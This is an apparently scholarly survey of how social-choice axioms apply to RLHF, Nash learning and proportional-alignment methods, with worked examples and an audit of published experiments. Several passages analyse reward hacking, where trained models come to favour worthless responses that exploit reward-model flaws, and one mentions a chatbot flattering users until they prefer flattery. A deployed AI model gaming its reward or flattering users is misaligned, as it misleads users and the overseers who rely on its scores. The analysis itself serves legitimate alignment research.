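The risk of misreporting in a system that learns from reports depends on who supplies the input, what they gain by changing it, and whether they would notice the gain. Annotators who never see the model trained on their labels can't learn which misreports work. A developer on Arena, however, gets a score for every version it tests. Researchers can look for profitable misreports by changing one participant's labels, refitting the model, and judging the result by that participant's original preferences. This test can miss profitable misreports if the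 search is too weak. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that some auctions designed by neural networks looked strategyproof during training only for this reason, and stronger searches found ways to gain.

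## From the reward model to the behaviour of the trained model

Most of the guarantees so far concern how a reward model ranks responses. Users see only what the policy writes after developers have trained it against the reward model, and this training can weaken or exaggerate what the reward model learned.

### How training turns scores into probabilities

For a single prompt, the usual objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

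$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{b} \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

Here π_base is the model before this stage. The second sum is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new policy has drifted from the base model, and b sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{b\,r(y)}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes log Z minus the divergence of π from π*, all divided by b. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

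In the colour example, the fitted reward was about 0.305 higher for red than for blue, although three of the five people preferred blue. If the base model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives red 1.36 times as often as blue when b is 1 and about 21 times as often when b is 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can magnify small aggregation errors in this way.

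A ranking axiom for the reward model doesn't guarantee that the trained model will produce higher-ranked responses more often. Under the formula, a higher score means only that training multiplies a response's probability by more. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and the reward model scores A one point higher, but the base model writes B nine times as often. When b is 1, the trained model still writes B 3.3 times as often as A, so most users get the worse response even though the reward model satisfies Pareto optimality. A becomes the more common response only when b exceeds 2.2.

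Ranking axioms also don't constrain the size of the scores, but the policy depends on it. With majority labels, blue scored 1.8 or 5.2 points higher than red, depending only on the penalty on large scores. When b is 1 and the base model is neutral, a 1.8-point lead makes blue 6 times as likely as red, and a 5.2-point lead makes it 181 times as likely.

### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

Some guarantees apply to the policy directly. Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution p over responses such that, for every other distribution q,

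$$\sum_y \sum_z p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0$$

In other words, no other distribution beats it in an average majority vote. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

In the Minneapolis cycle, Arab beat Gordon by about 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19. The lottery must at least break even against each candidate. Against Arab, for example, it gains 19 votes whenever it picks Worlobah and loses 225 whenever it picks Gordon, so it must pick Worlobah about 12 times as often as Gordon. The only solution gives each candidate a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so Arab gets 23%, Gordon 6% and Worlobah 71%. If all three margins were equal, each would get a third.

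Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Developers first train a preference model to predict what share of people would prefer one response to another. They then look for the unbeaten policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the exact solution is a maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random.

Nobody can list every possible response, so developers approach the solution through self-play. In each round, a response's reward is its win rate against the current policy. The exponential formula above then gives the next policy, with the current one as the base. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that mostly answers A gives C the highest reward. Once C is common, B gets the highest reward, and once B is common, A does. The policy may keep cycling, but its average over all rounds approaches the lottery.

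Besides Condorcet consistency, maximal lotteries satisfy independence of exact clones and a probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also satisfy a strong form of Pareto optimality, because they never assign positive probability to a response that everyone ranks below another. If a lottery did, moving that probability to the better response would produce a second lottery that beats the first.

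### What the exact solution loses in practice

Errors in the preference model affect some axioms more than others. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that Nash learning stays Condorcet consistent as long as the preference model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair, even if it gets the size of the majority wrong. They also study *Smith consistency*, which requires the policy to use only responses from the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. Nash learning guarantees this only if the predicted shares for each pair also add up to 100%. A language model used as the preference model can violate that condition if its verdict depends on which response comes first.

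Getting the direction of every preference right is hard when there are many responses. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) constructs cases in which the preference model is wrong about just one pair. With 100 equally likely responses and an error of 33 percentage points on that pair, the root-mean-square error over all pairs is below half a percentage point. Even so, no method that relies on this preference model can rule out a rival that wins at least 58% of comparisons against its policy. The paper's methods guarantee that the loss is at most proportional to the error times a coverage number, which is 1 divided by the base model's probability of its least likely response. For a model that can write almost any text, this number is so large that the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

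Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the base model to Nash learning too, and the result is no longer Condorcet consistent. Suppose 60% of people prefer blue to red, but the base model answers red nine times as often as blue. Blue's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than red's against any mixture of the two, so with b = 10 training multiplies the odds of blue by e, or about 2.7. The trained model answers blue only 23% of the time.

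Near-copies cause abrupt changes in the lottery's probabilities. When A, B and C form a cycle with equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. If B has a near-copy that 51% of people prefer to B and that does equally well against A and C, the lottery gives the near-copy B's entire third and B nothing. This is harmless if the two are paraphrases, but a tiny error in the preference model could reverse which of them gets the third.

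### Matching the spread of opinion

If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a Condorcet-consistent policy always answers A. Xiao and colleagues object that this ignores the minority and propose axioms for the whole distribution of responses. In this example, *preference matching* requires the model to answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. No policy can meet both requirements, so a developer has to choose between them.

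With more than two responses, preference matching requires the probabilities of any two to be in the same ratio as the numbers of people who prefer each over the other. Such a distribution exists only when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly. Xiao and colleagues prove that reward learning then recovers it, if the fitted scores r are converted into probabilities proportional to e^r. The trained policy has those probabilities only if b is 1 and the base model gives all responses equal probability. With b = 10, the 60–40 split becomes 98–2. Shi and colleagues prove that Nash learning can't guarantee a match in general either, whatever smooth, learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences it uses.

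*Group preference matching* extends the idea to preferences that don't fit one Bradley-Terry model. It divides the voters into groups that each fit one, finds the matching distribution for each group, and averages these in proportion to group size. Under Xiao and colleagues' definition, the result can depend on the choice of groups, although they state that it doesn't. For example, if one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, they split evenly on every pair. Treating them as one group gives each response a probability of 1/3, while treating them as two groups gives A and C 1/2 each and B zero.

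The ambiguity disappears if the model must fit each group's complete rankings, not just its pairwise splits. Each response's probability is then the share of voters who rank it first, a rule called random dictatorship, which Xiao and colleagues suggest as an approximation. But those shares can't be worked out from pooled comparisons. If all six rankings of A, B and C were equally common, every pair would again split evenly, yet a third of voters would rank B first instead of none. RLHF and Nash learning both use only the pairwise splits, so neither can satisfy this axiom.

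### Tests on trained language models

*Jackpot!* provides the cleanest comparison. It trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, one by standard RLHF and another by self-play, both from 2,048 simulated comparisons.

| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five voters, choosing between red and blue | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
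| The same voters, with green added | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| An even three-way cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The theory therefore predicts what real training does when there are three one-word answers and plenty of data. The experiment used profiles on which the methods must disagree, so it gives no evidence about how often they disagree in practice.

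Larger tests are harder to interpret. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a text-summarization model trained by Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained by RLHF. Nash learning optimizes for winning such comparisons, so this measure favours it.

Hosseini and colleagues left the model unchanged and computed a lottery over 64 sampled responses to each prompt. A language model judged the results against reference answers on 100 prompts per dataset. The win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarization, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions. The baseline was a single response from the base model, so these gains combine the effect of the lottery with the benefit of choosing from 64 responses.

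In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization, a practical version of self-play, on two open models. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They report win rates against OpenAI's GPT-4o, adjusted for length.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Direct Nash Optimization | Average length before and after Nash training |
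|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% | 2,237 and 3,786 characters |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% | 1,375 and 7,506 characters |

GPT-4o also rated the training responses, supplied model answers and judged the final comparisons. Each result comes from a single run. Three changes to the recipe, including leaving out GPT-4o's answers, each lowered Llama's score by 6 to 10 points, which is about the size of the lead over DPO.

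Tsai and colleagues state that the theoretical algorithm's guarantees do not apply to the practical one. The practical algorithm scores every response from 0 to 6 and trains on pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. Such pairs can never form a cycle, so the training data never includes the case that most clearly separates Nash learning from reward models. Even if the gains are real, then, they aren't evidence for the axioms.

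### Pushing too hard against an imperfect score

Even a rule that satisfies every axiom can produce a bad policy if the scores contain errors. Suppose one in a thousand of the base model's responses is worthless but exploits a flaw in the reward model, which scores it one point above all the others. When b is 1, the trained model gives such a response 0.3% of the time. When b is 10, it does so 96% of the time, and the model's average score is higher than before. Researchers call this *over-optimization* or reward hacking.

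It can also happen without training. Under *best-of-N sampling*, the system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. In the same example, the chance of returning a worthless response is 1% when N is 10 and 63% when N is 1,000. Hosseini and colleagues cite several studies in which the score kept rising with N while actual performance fell. The small model that Fang and colleagues trained declined in the same way.

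No aggregation axiom rules this out, because the axioms constrain how a rule treats the preferences it receives, and annotators may never have compared a response of the harmful kind. A preference model used in place of the reward model can have the same flaw.

A smaller b limits the damage but preserves more of the base model's faults. In the earlier example, where everyone preferred A but the base model wrote B nine times as often, b had to exceed 2.2 for the trained model to write A more often than B. With b = 3, the model writes A 69% of the time, and the worthless response in the current example appears only 2% of the time. A developer has to find such a compromise by testing, because the reward model's flaws can't be detected from its own scores.

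### When principles or tests replace annotators

Besides pooled human comparisons, developers train models with written principles, overall judgments by a language model, and automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. The theorems apply to these training signals to different degrees.

| Training signal | Who votes | What the aggregation theorems describe |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons pooled from many people | Annotators | How the fit resolves their disagreements |
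| Separate comparisons under each principle | Principles | How the fit resolves conflicts between principles |
| One model's overall judgment | A single judge | Only whether the fitted reward follows that judge |
| Automatic checks | Nobody | Nothing |

Hollender and Kraiczy have the second case in mind. Their model is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which written principles guide the comparisons. The mathematics doesn't depend on who the voters are, so the link to the Borda rule still holds, and Pareto optimality can still fail but is recovered when the comparisons are balanced. Pareto optimality is even more attractive here, since a response that is better on every principle should score higher.

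Majority axioms lose much of their appeal when the voters are principles. If a dangerous answer is more helpful and more honest than a refusal, it wins two to one despite being less harmless, and few developers would want that result. Average welfare has no clear meaning until someone decides how much each principle counts. Strategyproofness no longer applies to the voters, because they aren't people who could misreport their preferences, but the people who write the principles may still choose them strategically.

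Tsai and colleagues' scoring method is closer to the third case. GPT-4o judged each response on six criteria and gave it a total from 0 to 6. This resembles an election in which each criterion approves or rejects a response. But the totals are coarse, so two responses can tie even if one is better in every respect. Automatic checks involve no preferences to aggregate, but over-optimization is still possible because a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

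The balance between these signals can vary by model, so anyone applying a theorem has to find out which signals each stage of training used and whether a later stage could undo the theorem's guarantee.

### The last step before deployment

What users see also depends on the *temperature*, a setting developers choose that controls how randomly the trained model picks each word. For one-word answers, a temperature of T raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T. Odds of 1.36 become about 21 at a temperature of 0.1, the same change as raising b from 1 to 10. Tsai and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.001, at which a model almost always picks its most likely next word. That setting would remove nearly all the randomness of a maximal lottery, because the model would almost always give whichever answer was slightly more probable. The convergence proof for self-play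 also concerns the average of all rounds, whereas Tsai and colleagues evaluated single versions of the model.

To check whether a guarantee extends to the trained model, one can sample many of the model's responses at the settings users will get and have annotators compare them. For Pareto optimality, the relevant measure is how often the model gives a response that every annotator ranks below another of its responses. If this rate is much higher than the reward model's violation rate on the same responses, the problem arose after the step the theorem describes.

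## What axioms are for, and how to audit a new result

A trained model can satisfy an axiom that nobody had good reason to want. Whether a guarantee is worth having depends on what axioms are for, and alignment researchers disagree about that. Many want axioms to help them choose a rule, but others object to any axiom about preferences because they think preferences are the wrong basis for alignment.

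### Choosing a rule by its properties

Thomson's *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (2001) is a user's guide to the traditional approach. As Endriss and Schmidtlein summarize it, he advises starting from the properties that matter and seeing which rules have them. A researcher who starts from a rule and looks for a neat characterization of it may learn what distinguishes the rule, but not whether anyone should want it.

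Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose rules for AI in this way. One of their proposals combines people's judgments in an explicit step, rather than as part of fitting the reward model. Several people rank the same responses, a voting rule merges their rankings, and developers then fit the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues don't think every classical axiom belongs in this setting. Anonymity, for example, might be wrong if some annotators know much more than others.

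But axioms conflict, so they aren't enough to make the choice. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, along with the economist Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights. Suppose Ann ranks four options W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and Ben ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Ann has the final say between X and Y, and Ben between Z and W. Ann's right puts X above Y, and Ben's puts Z above W. Both prefer Y to Z and W to X, so unanimity puts Y above Z and W above X. Every option now ranks below another. No rule that accepts all preferences can respect both unanimity and the rights of two people.

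Dai and Fleisig warn against reading such results as proof that public input can't work. Which axioms are desirable depends on the decision, and a developer may be able to give up one that matters little.

### Translating the axioms

Dai and Fleisig also think the axioms need rewriting, because a reward model has to score responses and serve people that weren't in its training data. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population values one response more than another by at least some margin, the first response's reward must be higher by that margin too, even for unseen responses.

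However, translating an axiom can change its value judgment. Their version of Condorcet consistency replaces "a majority prefers it" with "people value it more on average", which they describe as capturing majority preference. But averages and majorities can disagree, as in the Pell Grant example, where mentioning the grant benefits users on average but makes 80% of them slightly worse off. The translated axiom requires a higher score for the response that mentions the grant, while the original requires the opposite. Anyone who uses a translated axiom should test it on a case like this before assuming it makes the same judgment as the original.

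### Rules and outcomes

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) goes further and treats an axiom as a property of a decision, which consists of a profile of ballots, a rule and an outcome. This separates requiring a Pareto optimal outcome from requiring a Pareto optimal rule. Anyone who has the ballots and the result can check the first requirement. The second also covers what the rule would have chosen with other ballots, so someone who sees only one result can't check it.

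The difference affects what developers can honestly tell people. Suppose a committee elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. One year there is no Condorcet winner, and the chair tells a member who insists on the Borda rule that the committee used it. That is misleading, because the committee would have ignored the Borda rule if there had been a Condorcet winner. A member who only wanted the Borda winner to win would have no reason to complain.

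The framework covers any kind of decision, but it doesn't help anyone decide which axioms to hold. Abramowitz and Mattei leave open how to elicit people's principles and turn them into formal statements. For now, the framework is most useful for working out what information a claim about a system requires.

### Doubts about preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected, rather than with the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of a group. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. If a chatbot flatters its users until they all prefer flattery, its flattering answers satisfy Pareto optimality, just as the answers of a chatbot that respected users' original preferences would.

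Defenders of social choice can reply that people also disagree about standards, so someone still has to combine their views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could choose a system's principles by vote. This answers the objection that preferences about individual responses are too narrow, but not the one about manipulation, since a chatbot could also influence people's views of the standards. An axiom about aggregation therefore needs a separate argument that its inputs deserve respect.

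### Condemning a rule and predicting its behaviour

Suppose a city counts votes from one street at half their value, and this has never changed a result. The rule violates anonymity, so the street's residents can still object to it. Used normatively, an axiom gives a reason to reject a rule for what it disregards, even if that rarely affects the outcome. The theorem by Ge and colleagues about majority labels can be used in the same way. A linear rule that uses only majority verdicts treats a 51–49 split and a unanimous vote alike. Someone who thinks unanimity deserves special respect has a reason to reject the rule before measuring its effects.

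A violation is not enough to condemn a rule, though, because Arrow's theorem implies that the rival rules violate axioms too. The critic also has to argue that this axiom matters more than the ones the rivals violate.

Predictions need different evidence. Suppose a troublesome profile arises on 2% of prompts, the reward model reverses a unanimous preference on half of these, and the trained model gives the worse response on half of those. Users then see the failure on 0.5% of prompts, but none of these numbers can be derived from the theorem.

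*What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) makes the related point that proving a theory of individual choice equivalent to a set of axioms doesn't improve its predictions. If 78% of people choose in a way that fits utility maximization, exactly 78% fit the equivalent axioms. Gilboa and colleagues still think that axioms can help researchers choose a framework when it is too early to compare theories with data. Much of alignment is at that stage, so axioms can be a reason to try a method there, but they aren't enough reason to trust it.

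### When training searches for the failure

The 0.5% calculation assumes that the trained model encounters failures at a fixed rate. Training can raise that rate, as it did in the earlier example of worthless responses that exploit the reward model. If a flaw of this kind affects a share p of the base model's responses and raises their scores by g, flawed responses make up half of the trained model's output when

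$$b\,g = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where b is how hard training pushes towards high scores. With a lead of one point, a one-in-a-thousand flaw takes over half the output at b = 6.9, and a one-in-a-million flaw at b = 13.8. Making the flaw a thousand times rarer only doubles the pressure needed. Best-of-N sampling is less dangerous in this respect. It needs about 693 samples to have an even chance of picking the first flaw, and about 693,000 for the second.

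The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Real training can only reward responses that the model produces. If a flaw appears in one response in a million, a run that samples 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of encountering it, unless training makes the flaw more common.

The size of the scoring error matters too. In Hollender and Kraiczy's three-voter example, everyone prefers the slightly better copy, but it scores about 0.002 lower than the original. With b = 10, training shifts the odds between the two by only 2%. Search therefore makes a rare violation important if the bad response scores well above its rivals, which isn't true of the near-copies in the best-known counterexamples. A violation rate measured on random pairs doesn't separate large scoring errors from small ones. The one-in-a-thousand flaw would reverse only about one pair in 500, although it could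 dominate the trained model.

### A method for proportional answers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a new rule and provide both proofs and experiments, so their work is a good subject for a full audit. (NLHF is Nash learning from human feedback.) They object that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, both RLHF without a drift penalty and Nash learning always give the first. They want a policy with four properties:

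- Monotonicity: if people move a response up their rankings, its probability doesn't fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks y above z, the policy gives y at least as much probability as z.
- Population-proportional alignment: if a share w of people rank a response first, its probability is at least αw. The number α is above 0 and at most 1, and may depend on the profile.
- Population-bounded manipulability: if the people who rank a response first misreport their preferences, its probability is still at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1. A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it is the whole population.

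Random dictatorship has all four properties, but pairwise comparisons don't contain the first-choice shares it needs. Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on those shares instead. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each rival, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest support in any pair. The method calculates this lowest support u for each response and makes the probabilities proportional to it:

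$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In one example, 30% of people rank three responses A, B, C; 45% rank them B, A, C; and 25% rank them C, A, B.

| Response | Ranked first by | Lowest support in any pair | Probability if everyone is honest | Probability if B's supporters rank A last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | 44% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 36% | 45% |
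| C | 25% | 25% | 20% | 25% |

The lowest supports add up to 1.25. Since no response's first-choice share exceeds its lowest support, every response's probability of winning is at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of its first-choice share. For B and C it is exactly 80%. The misreport raises B's probability by nine points here, whereas under the Borda rule it would take B from never winning to always winning. The method is therefore not strategyproof, but Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share w can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2.

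A developer can compute the 80% figure from the comparisons, without knowing anyone's first choice. Two responses' lowest supports can't add up to more than 1, so with M responses the total is at most M/2, and α is at least 2/M on every profile. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise shares can guarantee more than this. The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows, from 20% of the first-choice share with ten responses to 0.2% with a thousand.

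A variant multiplies each u by e^(su) before calculating the probabilities. Raising s shifts probability towards the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. No method can be both proportional and Condorcet consistent, as the 51–49 split shows.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first simulated 100,000 comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three simulated populations. In the first, 1,000 evaluators ranked ten colours. In the second, 80% of evaluators wanted answers for schoolchildren and 20% wanted answers for PhD students. In the third, 80% wanted friendly answers and 20% wanted unfriendly ones.

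The table shows the lowest ratio of a response's probability to its first-choice share, where 1 means a perfect match. The method's figures are for s = 0. For the films, the average lowest support was 0.189, which implies a ratio of at least about 0.26. The theorem implies an exact match when there are only two kinds of answer.

| Test | Ratio the theorem implies | Ratio measured | Baseline's ratio | Win rate, method and baseline |
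|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 films | at least about 0.26 | 0.49 | 0 (RLHF) | 60% and 78% |
| Ten colours | at least 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.00 (DPO) | 62% and 86% |
| Schoolchildren or PhD students | 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 (DPO) | 76% and 77% |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 (DPO) | 84% and 85% |

The first test measures win rates against a random film, and the others measure them against the model before training. The film results match the theory. Misreporting gained a group 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the new method with s = 1.

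All three language models fell short of the theorem. If the shortfall in the third test was on the minority's side, the model wrote for PhD students about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute the less pronounced trade-off in the last two tests to noise in GPT-4.1's classification of the answers. That noise can't explain the shortfall in the colour test, because they read those probabilities directly from the model. The training also included a penalty for drift from the original model that isn't in the theorem, and the algorithm fills in a 50–50 split for any pair that nobody compared.

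### The audit

| Check | Proved | Assumed | Measured | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The minimum ratio holds on every profile | Exact preference shares | Three language models, all below the minimum | How often other models fall short |
| Who can use it | Developers can compute the minimum from pairwise shares | First choices matter most | No user opinions | Whether users want proportional answers |
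| Testable assumptions | Pairwise shares don't determine first choices | Strict, complete rankings | Film rankings only | How many annotators have such rankings |
| Choice model | No need for Bradley-Terry | No labelling errors | Simulated choices | The effect of careless labels |
| Rule in use | The formula satisfies all four axioms | Training reproduces the formula | Training with a drift penalty | How much the penalty contributes to the shortfall |
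| Alternatives | A worst case of 2/M | A fixed list | 20 films, ten colours, two kinds of answer | Results for unrestricted text |
| Data | The limit u is never too low with exact shares | A known share for every pair | One comparison per prompt in the last two tests | How many comparisons are enough |
| Misreporting | A ceiling of (1 + w)/2 | Groups care only about their first choice | Small gains on films | Gains from adding responses |
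| Later steps | Nothing | Deployment keeps the probabilities | Colours at a temperature of 1 | Proportions at users' settings |

The entry on alternatives is serious because the method is sensitive to near-copies. If 60% of people prefer A to B, A gets 60% of the probability. Suppose the list instead contains ten versions of B that people like equally. Each version has 40% support against A and 50% against the others, so its lowest support is 40%. A's probability falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 10 × 0.4), or 13%. This violates no axiom, because the guaranteed minimum falls too. But a group could gain far more by submitting paraphrases than by misreporting its ranking.

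Sparse data cause a different problem. The proof fails if the estimate of u is below the true first-choice share, which is likely when the estimate is the lowest of many noisy percentages. Suppose a response has 60% support against each of 19 rivals, and ten annotators judge each pair. Its lowest observed support will be 30% or less about two thirds of the time. Labelling errors can also lower the estimate. If annotators err on 10% of comparisons, a response that everyone ranks first appears to have only 90% support.

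The proportionality axiom itself is open to challenge because it requires the model to sometimes give any response that someone ranks first. If 5% of people rank a dangerous answer first and α is 0.8, the model must give that answer at least 4% of the time. In the test with friendly and unfriendly answers, a perfect score would mean being unfriendly to one user in five, including users who wanted a friendly answer. Proportionality is more attractive for questions with several acceptable answers, such as which film to recommend.

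When there is a short, fixed list of acceptable options and every pair has been compared many times, a practitioner can expect the method to give minority favourites at least a known share. In the film test, this lowered the win rate by about 18 percentage points. For a language model that writes freely, the evidence supports expecting slightly more variety than DPO provides, but no guaranteed share for anyone.

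One experiment could change that verdict. Researchers could ask real annotators for their first choice among several distinct kinds of answer, train a model on the same people's pairwise comparisons, and sample its answers to prompts not used in training, at the settings users will get. If every kind of answer appeared at least as often as the computed minimum, the guarantee would have held in a working language model for the first time.
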